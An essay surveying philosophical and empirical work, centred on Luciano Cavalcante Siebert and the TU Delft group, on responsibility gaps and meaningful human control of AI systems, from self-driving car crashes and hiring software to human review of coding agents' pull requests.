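# Luciano Cavalcante Siebert on responsibility gaps and who answers for what AI systems do

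## Responsibility gaps and the idea of meaningful human control

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person can properly be held responsible for it. Suppose a self-driving car runs someone over. The driver had no time to react, the engineers could not have foreseen the manoeuvre, and the company broke no rule. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such gaps occur and what causes them. One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, which is the kind of control that allows someone to be properly held responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) recount in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that the British organisation Article 36 began in 2013 to demand such control over each individual attack. A soldier who presses a fire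 button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, would not have such control.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert belongs to a group at Delft University of Technology that has extended the idea to cars, hiring software and other civilian systems. He earned his doctorate in electrical engineering in Brazil, and his TU Delft profile page lists him as an assistant professor working on practical methods to keep AI under meaningful human control. With Giulio Mecacci, Daniele Amoroso and three others, he edited the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). A programme from the Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc (2024) lists him as co-director of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control when the centre launched that October.

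### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary view that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts surrounding it and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. With machines, people apply these conditions by dividing responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual. The operator accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on, as long as it keeps to the specification. Someone who burns down his house with a candle used in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

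This arrangement works only if someone can predict what the machine will do. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and chooses its route by comparing the terrain ahead with those images. It falls into a hole again, but this time no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision rested on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. The same difficulty arises when a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great expense.

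Matthias then traces the programmer's loss of control from one technique to the next. A programmer who writes out every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as facts or rules, so its maker can only test it and watch how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error while already in use, the maker has to permit errors because the system cannot adapt without them. Users often cannot catch these errors, since the machine is faster or has more information than they do. Neither maker nor user then has the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face harms that its traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

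The argument most directly establishes that nobody could foresee the *particular* failure. Someone may still be responsible for deploying a machine with a known tendency to fail, a possibility Matthias addresses only in footnotes. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, and he dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's reliability because it doesn't rule out errors. But people do blame one another for taking known risks, and several of the later objections start from this fact.

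In *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper with thirteen authors, five of them joint first authors, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues share this worry and add to its causes. They note that medicine and aviation have found morally acceptable ways to live with powerful technology, but that four features of AI make those solutions hard to transfer. Matthias described the first two: AI systems learn, so nobody can predict their behaviour precisely over time, and they are opaque, sometimes even to their programmers. Third, they affect many people with different expertise and preferences, including pedestrians who never chose to deal with an automated car, and responsibility can be spread so thinly that no one feels morally engaged. Fourth, they make decisions with little or no supervision, so people may notice harm only afterwards. The last two features would cause problems even if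 a system had stopped learning.

### Four gaps in one crash

"Responsible" has several meanings, and Matthias was concerned with one of them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing. A crash discussed in the paper shows how they differ. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car did not brake in time, and the human operator aboard did not intervene.

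Culpability means deserving blame for an outcome. There would be a culpability gap in the Tempe case if everyone involved had a legitimate excuse. The operator's would be that nobody had prepared her to watch a car drive itself, and the engineers' that they could not have predicted this failure. Such gaps do damage beyond the single case, because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care. They also make victims less likely to receive compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

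Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, who may ask without any wish to blame. The victim's family could ask the operator and the engineers why the car did not stop. If the software is opaque, or the work is so divided that none of them understands their own part in it, the family gets no answer. This is a gap even if a court has already found someone guilty. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. Arizona's authorities had opened the roads to such tests in order to attract technology companies, and they owed the public an explanation of that choice. A gap would arise if a private company held the information they needed and would not disclose it.

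Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to see that things go well. In Tempe, Uber's managers and engineers had this duty long before the crash. They would leave a gap if they saw only the technical progress from road tests, or if they recognised their duty to other road users but lacked the training or motivation to act on it. Abbink and colleagues note that the US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's insufficient "culture of safety" as a key cause of the crash.

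The division matters because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains its outputs may help an engineer answer the family's questions a year later without giving the operator any more time to brake. A no-fault compensation scheme pays the family but doesn't make anyone more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the faith in such single fixes "solutionism" and propose meaningful human control as a way to address all four gaps together.

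### Tracking and tracing

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take their account of control from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which drew it from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger but cannot do so fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their conditions therefore apply to the combination of people and AI programs that interact during operation, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call a human-AI system.

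The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had the facts been different. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the room and does not move when only the humidity changes. Similarly, a system tracks moral reasons if it would behave differently were those reasons different. Good results alone do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

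Tracing, the second condition, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately react to them, for instance with blame, because of those effects. In the thermometer comparison, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend it, tracing fails if the column moves at random or if the person has no idea that mercury expands and contracts. The term comes from cases like the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Tracing weakens Matthias's argument considerably, because lack of control at the moment of harm no longer rules out responsibility if someone knowingly set up the situation beforehand.

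Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited an autonomous weapon is but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. Conversely, a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may satisfy both conditions. The attack is then a crime for which the commander is responsible. Meaningful human control ensures that someone answers for the outcome without guaranteeing that the outcome is good.

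An engineer could not write a specification from these two conditions alone. The 2018 account requires a system to track human reasons but leaves open whose, and choosing among designers, users and legislators is itself a moral decision. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules as public authorities define them, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask how a program should recognise a moral reason, and whether every AI system has to. They ask whether the system should detect if its user understands enough, or whether protocols governing who may use it should handle that. In response, they propose four properties that designers can work towards. One is that a person's responsibility should not exceed that person's authority and ability to control the system. They leave it to case-by-case study to determine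 how much of each property is enough.

### Whether there is a gap to close

The case for designing control into AI systems assumes that, without it, there will be harms for which nobody is responsible, and that this is bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing in 2016 about military robots, accepted that there would be such harms but disputed that this is bad. They argued that society accepts that no one is to blame when a bridge collapses despite reasonable precautions, and that it can accept the same of robots if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, since no one has yet settled what reasonable precautions for AI are, and that letting technical experts set the threshold would allow them to excuse themselves. The reply is fair, but they also agree that some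 culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide which gaps the duty to design for control applies to.

Maximilian Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies the first point. He grants that AI poses a significant challenge for responsibility, but he describes the situation as one of abundance, in which many people are responsible for the harm. Tempe fits this description fairly well. The legal process settled on the operator alone, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves would also assign some blame to Uber and to Arizona's authorities, which makes three candidates for responsibility. If Kiener is right, nobody needs to design systems for human control just to ensure that *someone* is responsible. Such design would still help to sort out how much responsibility each party bears and to stop each from blaming the next. *Uncovering the gap* (2025), by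 Llorca Albareda, reduces the problem to the older puzzles of many hands and collective agency. On that view, the remedy has more to do with organisations than with anything peculiar to AI.

A rule for assigning responsibility afterwards might also close responsibility gaps. Gong (2025) would place responsibility primarily on people who voluntarily exercised the earlier control that led to the uncontrolled situation and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person, in which case the rule could close the gap without any redesign. Abbink and colleagues insist, however, that the law cannot declare somebody to be in control just so that somebody is accountable. Gong's rule partly meets this objection because it is based on control that a person really exercised. But along with the company that built a self-driving car,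 it seems to hold responsible the buyer, who chose to hand over the driving and hoped for an easier commute but may have had no means of understanding the risk.

The legal scholars Custers, Lahmann and Scott argue that several parties have overlapping liabilities in cases where others see a gap in liability. This would weaken the argument from compensation, because an injured pedestrian could recover damages whether or not any one person had meaningful control of the car. It would weaken the rest of the argument less. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that settling who pays does not settle who is responsible, and that liability rules do not cover risky conduct that has caused no provable harm.

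The revision most useful to designers comes from Herman Veluwenkamp, a member of the Delft group and one of the 2021 paper's thirteen authors. His *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) aimed to remove an ambiguity from the framework and make it easier to apply. In 2025 he proposed splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. An epistemic gap is a failure to know who is responsible, and better records or explanations could close it without changing anybody's control. A control misalignment occurs when control lies in the wrong place, and the direct remedy is redesign. Under this division, the demand to design in control applies only to misalignments, and it no longer depends on showing that nobody would otherwise be to blame.

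## Why responsibility should not exceed authority and ability

The third of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose ties a person's responsibility to that person's control. They took it from research on driver assistance. Flemisch and colleagues, writing in 2012, were working on European prototype cars that could take over most of the driving and hand it back, and they wanted a way to judge whether a division of work between driver and machine made sense. They proposed an ordering: ability should be at least as great as control authority, and control authority at least as great as responsibility. In symbols,

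responsibility ≤ control authority ≤ ability.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this ordering to human-AI systems in general and add a claim about who can bear responsibility. Their argument runs as follows.

1. An agent should have authority only over tasks it is able to perform.
2. An agent should be responsible only for tasks it has the authority to perform.
3. So an agent's responsibility should exceed neither its authority nor its ability.
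4. People and AI programs can both have ability and authority, but only people can bear responsibility.
5. So the control that an AI program exercises must be traced to responsible people, such as engineers, designers, operators, users or managers.

The first two premises rest on different grounds. Flemisch and colleagues call it unwise to give authority to someone who lacks the ability to use it, since others may get hurt. They call responsibility without authority and ability unfair to the person who takes the blame. Step 3 follows from these two premises, but step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. If only people can bear responsibility, one could equally conclude that nobody is responsible for what the program does. Step 5 needs the further premise that somebody ought to answer for every share of control. The ordering does not supply that premise, because it only sets an upper limit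 on responsibility, and a system in which nobody is responsible for anything stays within that limit.

### What counts as ability and authority

Flemisch and colleagues define ability as having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, tools and staff, so a person can have it at one moment and lack it the next. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a car that alerts its driver at the last second, which limits the driver's ability much as a missing steering wheel would. Even an experienced employer has no ability to control the selection of job candidates if they see an AI system's assessments only after the selection has finished.

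Authority is what an agent is allowed to do. Designers and employers usually grant it in advance. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it, which a captain exercises by taking over from a co-pilot. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues define control authority as the degree to which an agent is "enabled" to exert control. This definition overlaps slightly with ability, because a driver without a steering wheel is not enabled to steer either. The two concepts remain distinct if we treat permission as part of authority and the means to act as part of ability.

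The published article, in the journal *AI and Ethics*, reverses the relation between authority and ability in one place. Its practical advice in section 3.3.1 starts from the claim that "authority should not be smaller than ability", but a few paragraphs earlier it requires that authority not exceed ability. If both were true, authority would always have to equal ability, and every passenger with a driving licence would have a claim to drive. Flemisch and colleagues mention a tendency in this direction, especially among people who think highly of their own abilities, but don't make it part of the rule.

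In two cases in the article, drivers have authority over a car without the ability to use it effectively. In the first, a driver has final authority over a fully autonomous car but has lost awareness of the road, or has lost driving skill through months of disuse. The driver may intervene at any time but cannot do so effectively. The second case comes from prototypes built by Flemisch and colleagues. In an emergency too sudden for human reactions, the car took over, but the driver kept the authority to override it. They describe this as inconsistent with their own rule, but accepted it because the law required that drivers could always override the automation.

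The other case is a manager with final authority over hiring who signs off an AI system's recommendations without assessing anyone. The system in the article scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, and gives the employer no explanation of the scores. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat the two cases alike, but the driver cannot regain awareness in half a second, whereas the manager could perhaps have watched some of the interviews. If her responsibility shrank with her actual engagement, she could reduce it by paying less attention. The rule therefore has to be based on the ability a person could reasonably have had, including through earlier choices. A manager with a free week had the ability to assess candidates and did not use it, unlike one who had a single afternoon for three hundred candidates.

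### The moral crumple zone

People with final authority but little ability are easy to blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who bears most of the moral and legal responsibility for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

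Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had decided what information the operators could see, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that later became blocked and set off the accident.

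Calling blame misplaced requires a standard for where it belongs, which the ordering provides. The operators had authority over the pumps but lacked the information to use that authority well, and information is part of ability. Their responsibility should therefore be smaller than the headline suggested, though not necessarily zero. More of the responsibility should go to the control room designers and plant managers, who had more control over the conditions in which the operators worked.

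David Abbink, a co-author of the paper on the four properties, applies the same reasoning to cars in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). He argues that nobody can hold a driver responsible for an accident if the driver had too little time to take control back from the autopilot. Carmakers such as Tesla maintain that the driver is always responsible. They could add that drivers accept a duty to supervise the car, but a driver who accepts that duty may still have too little time to act.

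### Lowering the responsibility or raising the control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state their third property in two ways. In the abstract, it is a rule for assigning responsibility, which should be "commensurate with that human's ability and authority to control the system". In the body, it is a design requirement that the relevant people and AI agents have enough ability and authority for the people to act on their responsibility. Under the design requirement, engineers and organisations must provide the control that people's responsibility requires, whereas the assignment rule fits responsibility to the control people already have.

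Suppose a car warns its driver two seconds before handing back control, but drivers need ten. A court that follows the assignment rule will attribute little responsibility to a driver who crashes after such a warning. An engineer who follows the design requirement will make the warning come earlier, or have the car stop safely by itself when no one responds. Both remove the mismatch, though an earlier warning doesn't help a driver already facing trial. The court's ruling makes the car safer only if the manufacturer expects to be held responsible for the next crash and changes the design.

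The two versions can work together because people assign responsibility at different times. Flemisch and colleagues point out that organisations assign it before use, to motivate people to act, and that others judge it afterwards. The design requirement suits the forward-looking duty, because an employer who wants a manager to prevent unfair hiring has to give her the means to do so. Afterwards it is too late to change what she could do, so the assignment rule suits the backward-looking judgement.

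"Commensurate" also implies that responsibility should not be too small. If a manufacturer controls nearly everything about a car but bears almost no responsibility for it, its responsibility does not exceed its control but is hardly commensurate with it. According to the body of the article, those who exert more control should carry more responsibility, which supports this stronger reading. If the rule set only an upper limit, everyone involved could use it as a defence without anyone having a reason to accept responsibility.

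### When nobody has enough control

The main objection to limiting responsibility to a person's authority and ability is that this can protect scapegoats and still leave a responsibility gap. If the driver, the engineers and the managers behind a fatal crash each had little control over it, each would bear only a little responsibility. Their combined responsibility may still seem far too small for a death.

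Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a formal version of this objection. They model groups of people and AI agents and place four conditions on any division of responsibility among individuals:

- nobody is responsible without having contributed causally to the outcome;
- nobody's responsibility exceeds their capacity to predict the outcome;
- at least one participant bears a share that is more than trivial;
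- the shares add up to the whole.

In their model, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions if people and AI agents influence each other in a feedback loop and the AI agents' autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such loop. A rough calculation shows why there is a limit. If a doctor and a program make up the loop and each could foresee at most 40 per cent of what happened, their shares add up to at most 80 per cent, leaving 20 per cent unassigned. Below the threshold, a division that meets all four conditions exists. Above it, more oversight or auditing does not help unless the AI agents' autonomy is also reduced.

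The theorem limits prediction, which is only one part of ability, but it shows the same conflict. One cannot always cap each person's responsibility and still allocate all of it. The theorem's weakest assumption, when applied to moral responsibility, is that people divide a fixed amount of it. Two people who knowingly cause a harm together may each be fully to blame, and if many people are responsible, as Kiener argues, there may be more than enough responsibility to cover the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, under which courts hold several defendants liable together for a single harm. This can secure compensation, but one defendant may have to pay for more than it controlled, so the cap no longer applies to compensation.

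The most important reply available to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is tracing, which lets responsibility rest on an earlier decision. A company that releases a car knowing that its drivers will stop paying attention has both the ability and the authority to do otherwise when it makes that decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga's model leaves out such decisions because it holds fixed who interacts with whom during the period it analyses. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people to be able to decide that an AI system is unacceptable in a given context. Anyone who could have known that a system would be beyond everybody's control, and had the power not to deploy it, therefore had control over whether it was deployed.

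Responsibility cannot be traced to earlier decisions when no one could have known what would happen, because responsibility for those decisions is also limited by authority and ability. In the TU Delft interview, Abbink says that responsibility should lead to at least one person, in practice often an organisation or group. He holds that if the people and organisations involved are not aware of their responsibility, they must admit that the system is not under meaningful control and must not present it to users as if it were. That is a good reason to withhold such a system from use, but it does not settle who is answerable to someone the system has already injured.

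Training can raise people's ability. A driver can learn which situations the car handles badly, and a manager can learn what an interview score leaves out. But training does little for human reaction times, and automation tends to undo it, because people lose skills they no longer practise. A driver who has to take over in a difficult situation may therefore have had little recent practice. Flemisch and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation from 1983 that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

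Shared control is meant to prevent the loss of ability rather than repair it. A person and a program perform the same task at the same time, and neither has sole authority. Flemisch and colleagues compare this to a rider and a horse, where the rider can tighten or loosen the reins but both influence the direction. In their prototypes, the car gave up control only when it detected that the driver had taken over, for instance by pressing a pedal or applying force to the steering wheel. If the driver did not respond in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop. This avoids the dangerous situation in which the driver believes the car is driving while its software treats the driver as in charge.

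Shared control suits continuous physical tasks such as driving and robot-assisted surgery. It is harder to apply to hiring software that scores every candidate before a manager looks at any of them. It also does not help when events move too fast for a person to contribute usefully. Training and shared control reduce the cases where nobody has enough control, and tracing identifies someone responsible in many of the rest. A gap remains where nobody could have foreseen the harm at any stage.

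### A developer who approves a coding agent's changes

A coding agent is an AI program that can change software and submit the changes as pull requests, proposals that normally need approval before they join the shared code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the third property to the people who approve such changes. An organisation should establish what each person it names as accountable can authorise, alter, stop or reverse, and test this with that person's everyday permissions, not an administrator's. Control requires authority, tools, time and access to information, so someone who is allowed to cancel a release but cannot see what is in it does not have control.

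Suppose an AI agent adds a feature to an online shop, and its code also writes customers' addresses to a log file that many employees can read. The change is three thousand lines long and passes the tests, but its description does not mention the log. A developer with twenty other changes waiting approves it, and the addresses leak. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, count logging personal data among the ethical choices that look like implementation details.

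The reviewer had the authority to reject the change and the skill to recognise the problem. She also had the information, but it was somewhere in three thousand lines and she had little time to look because of the queue. Under the assignment rule, she is less responsible for the leak than if she had written the line herself. Whoever allowed changes of that size and set the pace of review had more control over what she could notice, and whoever configured the agent could have required it to report such choices.

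She was still better placed than the driver. Jarmak says code review can give reviewers unusually good access to evidence, because they can inspect the exact change, run tests, examine its history and delay the merge. If the developer could have returned the change as too long to review, she is responsible for approving it unread, even if she is not fully responsible for the leak. The programmer Simon Willison is stricter and calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. But if her employer would have punished her for holding up the queue, she had little real authority to refuse.

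Jarmak offers an organisation two repairs, which match the two readings of the property. It can equip the person for the responsibility, or move the responsibility to whoever already has the control. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) shows why a formal right to decide is not enough equipment. It reserves the final decision to merge for human reviewers, but concedes that a developer who relies too heavily on an agent may approve a confident and misleading security report. Cheong and colleagues write, "Approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it." They suggest changes small enough for one person to read, a second reviewer for sensitive choices, and a list of every choice that the original task left open. In the example, such a list would have brought the log file to the developer's attention. Nobody has yet tested these measures with software teams.

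The person assigned to approve changes may lack even the authority to stop them. Jarmak audited their own approval queue and found that scripts could bypass the step that was supposed to wait for a person. Jarmak therefore recommends testing whether a rejection blocks every route by which a change could go through. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for matching accountability to control in software teams is thin. The audit can reveal a mismatch, but there is no estimate of how common mismatches are and no agreement on how much control is enough.

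Contracts often assign responsibility without regard to whether the responsible party has matching authority and ability. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared the terms of service of widely used coding tools and argues that they fit autonomous agents poorly. The terms give users rights over the output and make them responsible for its correctness, however much of the work the agent did alone. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared such terms with the technical documentation of four coding tools. They found nothing described in the documentation that would record whether a user had done the checking the terms require. An approval shows that someone with authority approved the change, but not what that person understood. The "user" in these contracts is the customer who accepted the terms, which may be a company, so the contracts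 do not settle how much blame an individual developer deserves.

European law comes closer to the property. As Farrag and Saber note, Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not class coding agents as high-risk in themselves, and some already work with less oversight than the developer in the example provided. Farrag and Saber describe one tool that, according to its documentation, lets an agent approve changes below a risk threshold that a person has set once. The tool's terms still make the customer answerable for the code. If such a change leaks the addresses, no reviewer can be blamed for not reading it, and the choice of threshold may be the last human decision to which anyone could trace the leak.

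## Whether people blame drivers according to their ability

The ordering of responsibility, authority and ability is a claim about how people ought to assign responsibility. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do assign it that way by asking 250 licensed drivers to judge a fictional crash. They recruited the drivers through the online platform Prolific and excluded twelve who failed attention checks.

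In every version of the story, a partially automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it meets a situation it cannot handle. It asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed in what Robyn had been doing:

- supervising the car with full attention;
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds;
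- thinking about dinner for a few seconds;
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes;
- daydreaming about holiday plans.

The researchers classed the holiday daydream as a long distraction, lasting minutes, but the article's summary of the scenarios gives its length as "a few seconds". If participants read that wording, the comparison between long and short distractions is weaker than it looks. The comparison between attentive and distracted drivers does not depend on how long the daydream lasted.

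Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn would be of the situation, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. The researchers did not tell them how able Robyn was, to avoid biasing their answers.

### Less able drivers got no less blame

The main estimates, with 99 per cent confidence intervals, were as follows.

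| Relationship | Coefficient | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction and the driver's awareness | −30.9 | −34.9 to −25.8 |
| Distraction and the driver's ability, apart from its effect through awareness | −9.1 | −14.8 to −3.8 |
| Awareness and ability | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Distraction and the driver's responsibility | 10.2 | 0.3 to 21.5 |
| Ability and the driver's responsibility | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.23 |
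| Responsibility of the car, compared with the driver | −65.4 | −80.0 to −50.7 |
| Responsibility of the manufacturer, compared with the driver | −55.6 | −70.4 to −36.2 |

These are regression coefficients, not raw differences between groups. The researchers coded the attentive driver as −1 and the distracted drivers as +½, so the difference between them is one and a half times the coefficient. For awareness, the difference is about 46 points, and the average ratings are roughly 81 for the attentive driver and 34 for the distracted ones. The −65.4 for the car is an estimate for a driver whose awareness and ability are both rated zero, because the model allows the difference to vary with those ratings.

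The coefficient of 0.07 is the most direct evidence on the ordering. If one participant rated Robyn's ability 50 points higher than another did, the model predicts only about 3.5 points more responsibility, other things being equal. The interval runs from 3.5 points less to 11.5 points more. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) released the ratings in *Data for the study*, under an earlier title in which drivers' ability "does not impact their perceived responsibility". That is slightly too strong, since the interval includes a modest effect. A single rating is also a noisy measure of what someone thinks, and such noise tends to pull a coefficient towards zero. Even so, the interval excludes anything close to a one-point rise in responsibility for each extra point of ability.

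Combining the coefficients gives approximate average ratings of 75 for the attentive driver's ability and 73 for their responsibility. For the distracted drivers, ability fell to about 41 and responsibility rose to about 86. Participants therefore understood that distraction makes a driver less able to avoid a crash, but they blamed distracted drivers more.

One explanation is that distraction is itself a fault. Reading the news lowers Robyn's ability and also gives people a reason to blame Robyn, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. A cleaner test would keep Robyn attentive and vary how many seconds the car allowed for taking over. The daydreaming versions come closest to this, because Robyn never decided to stop paying attention. But participants blamed the daydreaming drivers about as much as those who chose to use the screen (a coefficient of −4.4, with an interval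 from −10.2 to 1.9). They did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer either.

### From the ratings to a "culpability gap"

Beckers and colleagues conclude that their results show a culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci used this term for harms where everyone has a legitimate excuse. Here it means that the driver gets more blame than is reasonable, while others who may deserve some of it get little.

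The ratings show how people assign blame, but they can't establish on their own that the blame is excessive. That conclusion also depends on a norm from Flemisch and colleagues that responsibility should not exceed ability. The researchers plotted the ratings of distracted drivers against a diagonal line on which responsibility equals ability, and they treat blame above the line as excessive. Someone who puts more trust in ordinary moral judgement could take the same ratings as evidence against the norm, so the case for the norm has to rest on other grounds, such as fairness.

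The diagonal also depends on the two scales being comparable, but a rating of 41 for "can Robyn take control" need not represent the same amount as a 41 for "how responsible is Robyn". The researchers call the line qualitative, and it's best read that way. Their finding that less able drivers got no less blame doesn't depend on the line.

The researchers also deliberately left the word "responsible" open to legal, causal and moral readings, and to responsibilities that come with a role. A participant who gave Robyn a rating of 90 may have meant that Robyn would be liable under the manufacturer's terms of use, or that supervising the car was Robyn's job. Neither is a judgement about how much blame Robyn deserves, so the experiment is less direct evidence about culpability than its conclusion suggests.

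### Whether an earlier choice justifies the blame

Participants also explained their ratings in writing. Most of their arguments concerned the role Robyn had accepted as the driver: Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to buy or drive it, should have known from the manual what it required, and could therefore foresee that the automation might fail. The few participants who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, assigned Robyn less responsibility.

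These arguments are a serious objection to the researchers' conclusion. If Robyn knowingly took on the duty to supervise, her low ability at the moment of the crash may not excuse her. Tracing, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept, rests on the same reasoning.

Beckers and colleagues reply that nobody can reasonably demand such vigilance. Even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods, and drivers' minds can wander without their noticing. Drivers may not know that automation has this effect on them, in which case they did not make an informed choice when they accepted the duty to supervise.

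The reply works better for some of the five drivers than for others. The Robyn who read the news decided to stop supervising a few minutes before the crash, knowing that the car required supervision. That decision justifies considerable blame, however little Robyn could do when the warning came. The daydreaming Robyn made no such decision and can be blamed only for the earlier choice to use the automation. A driver making that choice may foresee that the car could fail without foreseeing that their own attention will fail at the same moment.

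The attentive Robyn is the hardest case for the objection, because this driver did what the duty required and still received a responsibility rating of about 73. An earlier choice can justify that rating only if anyone who uses such a car accepts blame for whatever it does. Participants who reason from earlier choices should also hold the manufacturer considerably responsible for selling a car that needs constant supervision, but on average participants held it far less responsible than the driver.

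### Drivers who accept the duty to supervise

Of the 250 people recruited, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and 64 did so rarely. The researchers also told them nothing about the known limits of human vigilance. People who use such cars every day might judge differently and know more about their own attention.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of two Tesla systems. The interviewees used Autopilot mostly on highways, while Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version, could also make turns and follow a route off the highway. Both systems require the driver to stay alert and ready to intervene, and the interviewees generally accepted this responsibility. One expected to lose in court if they tried to blame Autopilot, and another said a wreck would not be Tesla's fault.

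Their readiness to intervene still varied. Drivers tended to be very alert with the test version, which they trusted less, and more relaxed with Autopilot on familiar highways. One said, "I'm typically less prepared because I'm more relaxed." Some put weight on the steering wheel so the sensor would detect hands. Others said automation made them more attentive because they no longer had to concentrate on keeping the car in its lane. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the more confident drivers were in a system, the less ready they were to correct it, and that the two systems do not fully meet the conditions for meaningful human control.

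The interviews support both sides of the dispute. Drivers accept the duty, as the participants in the blame experiment assumed, but accepting it does not keep them vigilant. Some also notice that their attention has dropped and carry on, which makes them more blameworthy than drivers who don't notice. The researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and relied on drivers' own accounts, so the interviews cannot show how often attention lapses. The original interviewers also did not design their questions to assess meaningful human control.

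Cavalcante Siebert returned to the subject as a co-author of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). In this driving simulator study, 24 people overtook traffic on a two-way road in an automated car. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In one mode, driver and car steered together throughout. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver applied enough force to the wheel.

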